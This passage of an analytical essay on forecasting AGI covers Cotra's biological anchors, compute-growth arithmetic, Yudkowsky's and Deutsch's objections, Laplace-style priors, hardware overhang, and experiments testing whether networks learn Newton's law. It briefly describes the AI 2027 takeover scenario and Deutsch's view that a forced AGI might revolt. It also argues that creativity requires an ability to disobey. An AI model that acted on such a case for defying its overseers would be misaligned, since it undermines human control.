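The procedure starts with the brain's speed, which Joseph Carlsmith had estimated for Open Philanthropy in 2020. One of his methods counts signals between nerve cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signal a second, and Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷. After comparing this range with the results of other methods, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He added that the software might be very hard to create, so Deutsch could accept the whole estimate.

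Cotra then used the brain's speed to estimate the total computation needed for training in six ways, which she called biological anchors. The simplest is the lifetime anchor. Someone aged 32 has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, which at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's median for this anchor is ten thousand times higher. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"*, a guide to the report, gives two of her reasons for thinking low figures implausible. People's inventions are usually less efficient than nature's, and if low figures were right, existing systems such as DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft, would already have had a good chance of being transformative.

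For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. She assumed about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm, roughly 10⁴ FLOP/s. Over a billion years this comes to around 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three more anchors assume that a network needs about as much computation as a brain for each second of experience, and as many parameters as networks of that kind usually have. Training then takes

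FLOP per second of experience × effective horizon × number of training examples

The effective horizon is roughly how much experience the network needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. It may be about a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. Cotra assumed about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience, so 3 × 10¹⁴ examples with a 30-second horizon would take about 10³² FLOP. The remaining anchor also assumes long horizons, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

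| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Network, horizon from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Network, horizon from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 per cent probability to all these figures being much too low. GPT-3, the largest language model at the time, had taken about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

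The figures assume the algorithms of 2020, so to estimate dates Cotra projected both how algorithms would improve and how much compute a developer could afford. She projected that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that varied with the anchor. Her chance of a transformative model by a given year is the probability that training one would take no more compute than a developer could afford that year.

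This came to 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid sounding too precise. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040. Epoch AI explains in a review of AI forecasts that she had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative" and become more confident that scaling up deep learning would meet it.

The insight view can be expressed in this framework, though not very usefully. A reviewer commenting on Cotra's announcement compared the report to a climate model because people who disagree with it can change the inputs instead of starting again. Someone who thinks data is scarcer than compute, for example, can move probability towards much higher thresholds. Deutsch would have to move nearly all the probability into Cotra's last 10 per cent. The date would then depend on when somebody finds a better method, the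 input Cotra said least about.

### A worked example

Take a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and assume that AGI needs 10³⁰, which is 2,000 times as much. If the largest run grows fivefold every year, reaching the threshold takes

ln 2,000 / ln 5 ≈ 4.7 years

If better algorithms also make each FLOP go three times as far every year, effective compute grows by 5 × 3 = 15 times a year, and the wait is

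ln 2,000 / ln 15 ≈ 2.8 years

| Assumed threshold | Growth of 5× a year | Growth of 15× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 4.7 years | 2.8 years |
| 10³³ FLOP | 9.0 years | 5.4 years |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 13.3 years | 7.9 years |

A forecaster who sets the threshold a thousand times too low predicts a date only 4.3 years too early in one column and 2.6 years too early in the other. Errors in the growth rate matter more, if growth continues.

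The growth in training compute may not continue, because of its cost. Suppose the first run costs $500 million and the price of compute falls at Cotra's rate. Without better algorithms, the run that reaches 10³⁰ FLOP costs about $270 billion, close to her spending ceiling of 1 per cent of American GDP. With better algorithms, the developer needs only about 90 times the first run's compute and pays about $21 billion. Algorithmic progress can therefore determine whether a developer reaches the threshold at all.

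The threshold itself is an assumption that nothing in this arithmetic tests, and if Deutsch is right, known methods have no threshold.

### Which inputs proved wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's inputs with what happened. It draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check a later version of the model. Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She ignored the lengthening of training runs, a fairly small omission. But she expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the later data showed 3.0 times. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she forecast. Over five years, growth at the actual rate would multiply it by about 140,000, and growth at her rate by about 600.

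Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on one paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much compute it took to match the performance of the Toronto network of 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress towards a transformative model, because researchers can improve directly on a narrow test but nobody could yet measure progress on the real task. Astral Codex Ten attributes her low estimate to the choice of test, since researchers had already found most of the easy savings on an old image task but had far more left to find on hard tasks. The arithmetic supports this, because a halving every 16 months is 1.7-fold progress a year, and Cotra's estimate would have been much too low even if she had used that rate unchanged.

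The later version that Crox checked was Tom Davidson's 2023 model. Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, defined effective compute as physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, and added the effect of AI systems taking over AI research. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With Epoch AI's newer numbers, the same model gives 2030. The model assumes that AGI comes from improving and enlarging networks of the present kind. Deutsch denies this assumption, so the revision can't be evidence against him.

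AGI had not arrived when the retrospective appeared, so only the growth rates had been tested against data, not the thresholds. Astral Codex Ten notes that 2030 matches what forecasters now expect, but this is weak confirmation, because many of them had been watching the same trends. The model's forecast was also too narrow. It gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast, partly because, as the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out, Cotra had entered the rates of progress as single numbers rather than ranges.

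### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that better inputs would not have helped. In his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he noted that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but that nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with that much power. Brains and computers use electricity too differently for the comparison to be useful, and he thought the same was true of FLOP. He also observed that such forecasts tend to put AGI about thirty years away, as Cotra's did.

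But he expected AGI sooner than Cotra did. He thought new ideas could change the problem in ways that a yearly rate of algorithmic progress would not capture. For example, an engineer could not have built a practical aeroplane in 1900 at any price, but could in 1920. Since many clever people were looking for such ideas, he thought that either deep learning would succeed early or somebody would find a better method before the 2050s.

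Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI, replied later that month. He had already defended the report against other sceptics on Cold Takes, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. There he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but valued the report for setting limits on the date rather than naming one. If a developer could eventually get a transformative model by brute force, a cleverer method would only bring the date forward. Supporters of the report can also answer the comparison with watts by pointing out that Kaplan and colleagues had measured how networks improve with FLOP, whereas nobody had found that they improve predictably with the power they draw.

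Events have favoured Cotra's method over Yudkowsky's objection to it, but his expectation about the date has held up better than hers. Astral Codex Ten finds no change of paradigm up to early 2026, and judges the largest departure, the use of much more test-time compute from 2024, too small to count as one. Deep learning paid off faster than Cotra had expected.

Yudkowsky and Deutsch both say that forecasters cannot foresee the crucial idea, but Yudkowsky concludes that AGI may come sooner than the compute forecasts suggest, while Deutsch expects it much later. They differ because Yudkowsky treats the new idea as an additional route to AGI, whereas Deutsch thinks it is the only one. Karnofsky's calculation gives a latest date for AGI only if brute force would eventually work.

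### Counting ideas and counting years

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, built a forecast for a world in which progress depends on ideas. It listed past insights at least as important as the LSTM, the network design that Transformers later overtook, and fitted a straight line to their number since 1945. A user of the model then has to guess how many more AGI needs. One option is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of needing more than k times the insights found so far is k^−α. If insights keep coming at a steady rate, and people took T years to find the present stock, the chance of AGI within another t years is

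1 − (T / (T + t))^α

In its review, Epoch AI puts the model's probability of AGI at 4 per cent by 2030, 8 per cent by 2050 and 15 per cent by 2100. With T = 73 (the years from 1945 to 2018), an α of about 0.22 gives nearly the same figures. That α also implies a 60 per cent chance that AGI needs more than ten times as many insights as people had found by 2018.

That assumption produces nearly all of the forecast's pessimism, but the list of past discoveries doesn't support it, because the list can't show how many ideas are still missing, only how often researchers have had good ones. The steady rate is also doubtful, because the easiest ideas may have come first, or researchers may now find ideas faster because there are more of them. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five models by how much they trusted them, they gave this one 3 per cent and Cotra's 50 per cent.

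One can also ignore ideas and count only years. Suppose people have tried to build AGI for 70 years without success. For something that has never happened in T years of observation, Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, recommend t / (T + t) as the chance that it happens in the next t years. For the next ten years this gives

10 / (70 + 10) = 12.5%

The formula is the Pareto one with α = 1. It gives an even chance of success within another 70 years. Sevilla and Erdil derived it to correct an older rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which gives different answers depending on how one divides up time. After a decade without an earthquake, Laplace's rule gives a 33 per cent chance of one in the next decade if the decade counts as one trial, but 48 per cent if it counts as ten one-year trials. Their formula removes this inconsistency, but they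 warn that it still gives too high a probability when there was good reason from the start to expect a long wait.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tries to correct for that. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, and since then has heard only how much effort and compute went into the field and that nobody has built AGI. If this person thought the chance of success in the first year was 1 in X, then after n years of failure the chance of success in the next t years is

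t / (X + n + t − 1)

Laplace's rule corresponds to X = 2. After 64 years without AGI, it gives a probability of 16/81, or 20 per cent, that AGI arrives in the 16 years from the end of 2020 to the end of 2036. Davidson rejects the rule because it would have given AGI an even chance in 1956 of arriving within a year, which nobody should have believed. His central choice is X = 300, which gives 16/379, or 4 per cent.

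He finds that the years of failure hardly change the forecast. With X = 300, the chance of success within 16 years was 5 per cent at the start, and 64 years without AGI have lowered it by only one percentage point. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely by 2036 must therefore have expected it to be extremely hard before anyone tried.

The unit used to measure effort matters more. Measuring effort by growth in researchers' work instead of calendar years raises his central figure to 8 per cent, and measuring it by growth in compute raises the figure to 15 per cent, because both were growing fast. His overall estimate was 8 per cent by 2036, and the inputs he considered plausible gave results from 1 to 18 per cent.

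| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Cotra, 2022 | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 |
| Davidson, 2021 | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 |
| Median Group | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 |

The models define their targets slightly differently, but that can't explain a gap this wide. Giving equal weight to Cotra's first forecast and the Median Group's puts the chance by 2050 at about 28 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from Cotra's forecast, so the result depends mainly on how likely one thinks known methods are to be enough.

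### Hardware overhang

If AGI requires an idea that nobody has had yet, chips will keep getting cheaper and more numerous while people look for it. Suppose somebody then finds a program that learns as efficiently as a person and runs at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could run 4,000 copies of it at human speed. If the chips could share the work of training, they could also do all the computation of a 32-year lifetime, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about three days. This surplus of computing power, called a hardware overhang, grows for as long as the search continues. If the computing power of the largest machines grows fivefold a year, a five-year delay in finding the idea would multiply the compute available by about 3,000.

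If creativity arrives in a jump, as Deutsch expects, the discovery would also come with little warning. A month before it, the field would look much as it had for years, apart from having larger computers. On the scaling view, systems should be able to do half of a job before they can do all of it, and a forecaster can follow the trend.

Policy can also enlarge an overhang. The LessWrong post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI* describes a model in which halting software improvements could make the later takeoff faster if AGI is near, because more AI systems could be run as researchers when the takeoff starts.

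There are reasons to expect something less abrupt. The first working version of an idea is often wasteful, and might need a thousand times the compute of a good one. Deutsch would also expect a new AGI to need an upbringing, and three days of computation are no use without something to learn from. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a 2023 podcast conversation, Deutsch calls runaway self-improvement one of the least plausible parts of the usual disaster scenario. He says a machine would have to do experiments to get better hardware, and experiments take time however fast the machine thinks. This is a good argument against endless acceleration, but it does not apply to the first few thousand copies, which would run on existing chips.

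### Whether anyone can predict a discovery

Deutsch has a more basic objection to these forecasts, which he takes from Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on knowledge that people do not yet have. Applied to AGI, the argument goes like this:

1. To predict an idea in full, one has to state it, and anyone who can state it already has it.
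2. Nobody can therefore predict the content of a future discovery.
3. When people make a discovery depends on its content, because the content determines which problems they must solve first and which other ideas they need.
4. Nobody can therefore predict when people will make a particular discovery.
5. AGI depends on at least one idea that nobody has had.
6. Nobody can therefore predict when AGI will come.

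Deutsch told Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, that if someone had asked in 1900 what knowledge would be needed to generate as much electricity as people wanted in 2000, nobody would have mentioned the uranium atom. A machine built in 1900 without the ability to think about uranium, he said, would never have invented nuclear power. He believes small improvements don't avoid this problem, because any fixed list of permitted ideas eventually leads to a dead end.

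The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the third is weaker. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Engineers kept roughly to that pace for decades through inventions that no one could have described in advance. When thousands of people work on a problem and many different ideas would help, their total progress can be predictable even though no single idea is.

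Moore's trend did not show when a particular invention would appear, though. A forecaster can reasonably extend a trend if AGI needs a long series of modest improvements, as many supporters of scaling think, but has no trend to extend if it needs one great idea. The argument about prediction therefore can't settle the dispute over scaling, because anyone who uses it against a forecast based on compute has already assumed the fifth step.

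### Deutsch and Pinker on probability

Walker asked both guests whether it makes sense to put a probability on a single event, such as AI causing human extinction. Deutsch thinks it rarely does. People's expectations vary in strength, but in his view a number adds no more than saying "very sure" instead of "sure". He accepts probabilities for processes that are actually random, such as which doctor a patient happens to see. But whether AI will destroy civilisation depends, he thinks, on vast numbers of unknown influences, so a number would describe only somebody's state of mind.

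He also thinks the question is a trap. Someone who answers zero or one is saying that no evidence could change their mind. Someone who answers one in a million will hear that the end of civilisation is infinitely bad, so even that chance justifies any precaution. That argument depends on treating the loss as infinite. Someone who considers the loss enormous but finite can answer one in a million and still reject some precautions as excessive.

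His objection also applies to the 12.5 per cent, since researchers do not get their ideas from random yearly draws. Davidson had anticipated this objection. He presents his figures as reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances, and argues that the formula can be useful even if the yearly trials are fictional.

Pinker defended numerical forecasts by pointing to their record. People who bet on their forecasts have a reason to be careful, he said, and writing down a probability helps them avoid well-known mistakes. He cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that pundits with big ideas did worse than people who patiently collected data and adjusted their estimates. To forecast terrorism, for example, such a person starts with the number of attacks in recent years and raises or lowers the estimate as news comes in.

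Deutsch replied that people with real explanations use them to make money in markets instead of writing newspaper columns, so comparing forecasters with pundits means comparing them with people who have already failed. This only partly answers Tetlock, whose experts included academics and government advisers. Deutsch said he would still bet on explanatory knowledge, but conceded that "extrapolating trends is also a kind of explanatory knowledge, at least in some cases".

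He did not say which cases, but presumably he meant those where a forecaster can explain why the trend should continue. Much of Cotra's forecast of affordable compute meets that standard, because companies have competitive reasons to build data centres and chipmakers can say how they expect to cut costs. Her thresholds do not meet it, because no theory connects a number of FLOP with the ability to do science. Pinker's appeal to Tetlock is also limited, because most of Tetlock's questions resolved within a few years. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, so success in forecasting next year's elections is little help in judging whether AGI will arrive in 2040 or 2100.

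Deutsch made his own forecast in the same conversation. He saw no sign of AGI on the horizon, and guessed that people would be discussing AI and not AGI "for a very long time yet". This is hard to reconcile with his argument, because if nobody can predict when an idea will come, nobody can say that it will come late. The absence of signs doesn't support his forecast either, because if AGI comes from a sudden idea, there would be no signs the year before. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford gave a speech dismissing the prospect of useful power from the atom as moonshine, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading about it in the newspaper.

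The most charitable reading is that Deutsch's "I would guess" was a personal hunch, and that his real claim was about existing systems. He has an explanation of why they will not turn into AGIs, and by his own standards he may predict from an explanation. But this explanation rules out only one route to AGI, so he needs a further reason to think that AGI is not coming soon. The calculation from 70 years of failure makes AGI within ten years unlikely, but he rejects probabilities of that kind.

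His guess about timing matters because he draws a practical conclusion from it. He told Walker that the disagreement about AGI currently has no consequences for things like hiring safety researchers. He also supports this conclusion with an argument that does not depend on timing, that studying AGI safety now is like studying starship safety when nobody knows how a starship would work. This is a reasonable point about how much anyone can learn in advance, but with a large overhang there might be very little time to learn it afterwards.

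## 2022–2025: Deutsch and his followers on language models

Deutsch's guess about timing rested on his claim that existing systems will not turn into AGIs. When Patel interviewed him in January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, they argued mostly about people and animals. Patel doubted that everybody can explain whatever the cleverest people can. He said that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level in a literacy survey and cannot, for example, add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answered that so many people can't all have defective brains, so the difference must lie in their software, meaning what they have learned and care about. He gave the example of Brett Hall, an Australian who explains Deutsch's books on a podcast and would like to speak Mandarin, but has never wanted it enough to learn.

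Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, and that skull size correlates with IQ at about 0.3. He suggested that if people with better hardware think better, a program with better hardware might too. Deutsch said that correlations are everywhere, and that adults might treat twins alike because of some trait nobody has identified. This is a weak answer to the twin figures. But the skull-size correlation accounts for only 9 per cent (0.3²) of the variation in IQ scores. It also describes differences between people, so it can't show whether extra hardware would give a program an ability it lacks altogether.

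Deutsch said that a dog caught in a bush, like the cat that opens doors, only follows its inherited program. It just shakes itself, because it has no program for briefly making things worse to get out. In his view neither animal creates anything, and he later said much the same about language models.

By the end of 2023 Deutsch was speaking warmly of large language models (LLMs). On Walker's podcast he said he didn't want to lose ChatGPT because somebody thought it would kill us. In 2025, on Strange Loop, a podcast from the AI company Sana, he estimated that he writes perhaps twice as fast with LLMs, and he expected them to speed up progress as printing and the internet had. He complained that people think he is "down on LLMs" because he keeps saying that they are nothing like an AGI. He said they are going in a great direction, but one that is "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI.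 His tone had changed more than his claim, since he had already called AI the opposite of AGI in the talk that he and Siskin recorded.

Deutsch's view of timing shifted a little. In 2023 he guessed that AGI was a very long way off. On *Strange Loop* he wished for enough theoretical progress to estimate whether it would take a while or come fast. This fits his belief that nobody can predict discoveries better than his earlier guess did. When the hosts asked what a sign of AGI would look like, he said it would be a book or paper, not something in the machine. It would explain what general intelligence is and why any program with a certain property would have it. On this view, a forecaster should look for such a publication and ignore test scores. But if somebody made an AGI without understanding it, as evolution made people, there would be no such publication.

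Deutsch and those who share his approach claim that language models recombine what people have written and don't explain anything, that they don't choose their own problems, and that a program can't be both obedient and creative.

### Recombining and explaining

Deutsch had put a ChatGPT poem about electrons on his website, and Pinker told him it was pretty creative. Deutsch called this a matter of how we use words, since even a calculator can produce a number that nobody has seen before. He is right that novelty is easy to produce. Almost certainly nobody has ever written down the product of two random twenty-digit numbers. But nearly every new string of words is nonsense, and a poem about electrons has to make sense and be about electrons. Pinker was praising the poem for being both new and good, and a calculator's output doesn't have to be both.

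Deutsch could set a poem aside because it isn't an explanation. But he had told Patel that people who swap scary stories round a campfire are doing the same kind of thing as forming an explanation, and ChatGPT can write such a story. Deutsch can answer that two very different processes may produce the same story, and that only the human one is creative. That may be true, but then the story alone isn't evidence of creativity, and he needs another reason to call the people at the campfire creative.

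Patel also raised AlphaZero, which began as an almost blank network. If somebody trained a blank network on financial history and it made a fortune, he asked, wouldn't the AI have worked out the trades? Deutsch thought this possible in chess but not in the economy. A trading machine could make some money, but he would credit its builder, who had the idea of how to search. Most economic value, he said, comes from new ideas such as the smartphone, which many people expected to fail and which no program short of an AGI could have had. His argument is more convincing for the smartphone than for the trades, because a trading network's builder might know none of its rules, just as AlphaZero's designers supplied none of its openings.

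On *Strange Loop*, Gustav Söderström of Spotify argued that since engineers roughly copied the biological neuron and the resulting programs write much as people do, the simplest explanation is that the programs do what people do. Deutsch denied that the output is similar. He added that people also do many mindless things, such as adding 357 to 753, and that much of what they say only applies knowledge they already have. Söderström's argument is weak because artificial neurons are only loosely like real ones, and a network learns from far more text than any child hears. But Deutsch's reply depends on distinguishing mindless human sentences from the rest, and he didn't explain how to do that.

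Dennis Hackethal, a software engineer who shares most of Deutsch's philosophy, argues that nobody has understood Deutsch's test of a good explanation, which is that it is hard to vary. He relies on Deutsch's own maxim that if you can't program something, you haven't understood it, and says nobody can program a measure of how hard an explanation is to vary. Hackethal has also gone further than Deutsch in guessing how creativity works, suggesting that ideas copy themselves, vary and compete inside a single mind. If he is right, a creative program might need a great deal of computation, since evolution by trial and error usually does.

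The most common reply from the scaling side is that developers have built machines that use language fluently, even though nobody knows in any detail how people produce sentences. So people can build a machine with an ability they don't understand, and creativity might be another such ability. Deutsch's followers can say that fluent language turned out to need less thought than everyone supposed, as chess did. They may be right, but they could say the same about any ability a machine acquires, including science.

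### An experiment on orbits

Researchers can test whether a network that predicts well has also learned the explanation, provided they already know what the explanation is. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict its position. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between the sun and the planet:

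F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would get from Kepler's laws to Newton's law of gravitation.

They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded every body's position at regular intervals. To turn the positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. Then they trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token, going through the 20 billion tokens 25 times. By the usual rule, training took 6 × 1.09 × 10⁸ × 2 × 10¹⁰ × 25, or about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3's training took. The network predicted orbits in unfamiliar solar systems extremely well. Even a hundred steps ahead, its average squared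 error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

In Newton's mechanics, the next position follows from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the system's state. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small sets of examples in which the right answer was a simple function of the state. They further trained a separate copy of the network on each set, then compared the copies' answers for new orbits. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should give similar answers for similar states. This one often gave different answers for nearly identical states and similar answers for very different ones.

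They also trained the network further to predict the force directly, using 1 per cent of the true forces along the orbits of our solar system, but it predicted the rest badly. They repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best described the network's answers. Five samples gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The task was possible, because the search found Newton's law all five times when it was run on the predictions of a very simple program that received the state directly and looked up the two most similar known cases.

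That comparison slightly favours the simple program, because it received the planet's mass. The network could not work out the mass from the orbit, since a light planet and a heavy one follow the same path round a star. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by revealing two true forces from each test system, so only the distance was left to account for. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the results were no better.

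Experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict so well without learning the state. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on lists of moves, and nearly every move the networks predicted was legal. When the researchers had one of them reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board usually allowed the same moves as the right one. The network had learned little about the board beyond what it needed to predict moves. Still, the training raised a Transformer's accuracy at judging which player had more pieces from 75 to 96 per cent.

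None of these networks had been trained on physics books, so Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models that had been: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with a number attached to ten of them, and had to supply the other numbers. The researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, but anyone who guesses this can work out the rest with a calculator. In the sample prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the number is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance there is 728.3, and multiplying the two gives 0.0212, which stays constant under Newton's law. At the last position the squared distance is 656.5, so the missing number is 0.0212 / 656.5, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. The models mostly did badly, although they could all have stated Newton's law. The trial was small, with five solar systems and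 one prompt format, and developers have since replaced all three models.

Deutsch's side can fairly cite the main experiment as a case of nearly perfect prediction without explanation, but it doesn't show that networks of this kind can't learn the explanation. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the 7,000 bins. A network starts out treating neighbouring bins as unrelated, so it has to learn from data which positions are close together. Vafa and colleagues' network had learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud in its internal map. The network could hardly find a law that depends on distance without representing distances accurately.

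Improving the network's design helped more than adding data. In small trials, Liu and colleagues found that when they doubled the number of bins, the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to keep its map equally accurate. With 7,000 bins, the gains from adding data slowed markedly as the dataset grew. The network did better when they gave it plain coordinates and added noise to its training examples so that small errors didn't build up. It then learned to predict orbits by Kepler's method, fitting an ellipse through the past positions and continuing it. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, they report, it came to represent Newton's forces.

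Supporters of both views can cite this result. The changes contain no law of gravity, and a supporter of scaling would call them refinements of a known method. But Liu and colleagues tried a short memory because they knew from Newton that, over short intervals, a planet's last two positions determine its next. People also had to recognise the numbers inside the network as forces. And a network trained only on orbits cannot discover that the same force pulls an apple to the ground, which was a large part of what Newton explained.

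### Choosing a problem

On *Strange Loop*, Deutsch contrasted mental arithmetic, which has a well-defined objective, with gardening. A gardener has no fixed idea of what the garden should be, and keeps guessing at it while working. Deutsch told Pinker something similar about the word "algorithm", which in mathematics means a procedure that is certain to finish computing a particular thing. If somebody asks Deutsch to solve a problem in physics, he may come back in a year with a solution, or say that he has failed or that the problem is insoluble. So he prefers to call a person a program, not an algorithm. His followers add that language models have no curiosity, which scientists commonly name as the source of their best ideas.

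This fairly describes how people use chatbots, which wait for a question and then answer it because developers train them to. A chatbot that ignored users' requests to work on problems of its own would lose customers, and its trainers would correct it. Chatbots' failure to pursue their own problems is therefore poor evidence that a network can't. A programmer can also have a model list open problems, pick one and work on it, revising the choice as it goes. Deutsch could reasonably reply that the programmer has only set the model a larger problem, though parents and teachers also set people many of their first problems.

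The claim also matters less for forecasts than for philosophy, because most employees work on problems that somebody else has chosen.

### Obedience

Pinker doesn't support scaling. He thinks "AGI" is incoherent, because intelligence is a set of mechanisms that each suit particular problems, and he sees no reason to expect a chatbot to learn to drive. But he rejected Deutsch's claim that a creative program can't be obedient. He followed the philosopher David Hume in treating a system's goals as separate from its intelligence, and asked why a powerful computer should care whether it was a slave. He thought it could be completely free in how it looked for a new melody or a cure, and have no wish to do anything else.

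Deutsch answered that he wouldn't call such a system general. In 1900, a machine looking for a better way to generate electricity would have had to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy. He said it would need values to make that choice, and the ability to change them, or it would reach a dead end once it had tried everything its original values allowed.

The example shows that a creative system must be able to change its plans, but not that it must be able to give up the aim of generating electricity, which was Pinker's question. A better example for Deutsch would be a researcher in 1800 whose task was to improve bloodletting. The right discovery was that doctors should stop doing it, and a machine that couldn't question its task would never have made that discovery. Pinker could reply that the machine should have had the broader aim of curing people. Deutsch would then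 ask who would find the mistakes in that aim, and he could ask the same of any broader one.

People can be both obedient and creative for long periods. Johann Sebastian Bach, whose creativity nobody doubts, wrote cantatas for his employers in Leipzig, at times one a week. He also quarrelled with those employers for years, so Deutsch could argue that Bach was able to refuse but usually chose not to. On that reading, creativity requires the ability to disobey but not actual disobedience. An observer would struggle to tell whether a helpful chatbot lacks that ability or has had no reason to use it.

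If Deutsch is right, developers who train a program to do as it is told are training it away from creativity, and larger computers won't help. He also concludes that forcing an AGI to work would be slavery, and thinks a slave revolt is the most plausible way an AGI could cause a catastrophe.

### Hall on *AI 2027*

Hall has applied this view to forecasting in a long series of videos about *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems learn to write software better than people, take over AI research and become far more intelligent than any human by about the end of 2027. Hall calls this prophecy because it depends on discoveries that nobody has made. He is repeating Popper's argument, which has little force against people who expect a long run of improvements to known methods, as the AI Futures Project does.

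People who adopt Hall's critique often forecast that AI will remain a tool and won't cause lasting unemployment. They think their account of language models implies that AI will remain a tool. The forecast about unemployment doesn't follow from that account, because a machine can take over bookkeeping without creating an explanation.

The scenario also relies on copying. In March 2027 its fictional company runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer. Deutsch has argued against expecting much from copies, although he was talking about AGIs. Joel Hellermark, Sana's founder, asked him on *Strange Loop* whether a billion minds like his would be a massive advantage. Deutsch thought two might be. He said that under the economic law of comparative advantage, people are valuable because they differ, and identical copies would all compete for the same job. Söderström suggested that two copies could do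 two lifetimes of thinking. Deutsch said this would help if one life followed the other, but two copies working side by side would do the same thing.

He is partly right, and the scenario allows for diminishing returns, since its 200,000 programmers make algorithms improve only about four times as fast. But comparative advantage explains why different people gain from trade. It doesn't imply that a second worker with the same skills is useless, and two identical surgeons can treat twice as many patients as one. Copies also needn't stay identical, because a company can give each one a different problem. Even two copies with the same problem soon diverge, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random.

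## 2022–2025: how much progress came from compute and how much from ideas

*AI 2027* relies on AI programmers improving algorithms quickly, and Ajeya Cotra's forecast was wrong mainly because people had improved them faster than she expected. Both sides can claim such improvements as evidence. Supporters of scaling see them as routine refinements, while Deutsch's side can say they are ideas, and that progress depended on ideas all along. Choosing between these readings requires knowing how much the new methods contributed and what kind of ideas they were.

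### Measuring an idea in FLOP

Researchers usually measure a method by the compute it saves. If a network trained with a new method scores as well as one trained with the old method and ten times the compute, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. Developers tend to change methods and compute together, so researchers fit a formula to many models and credit methods with any improvement that the extra compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate technical progress, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain.

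Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from Hoffmann's formula for the loss and let the passing of time act like extra parameters and extra text:

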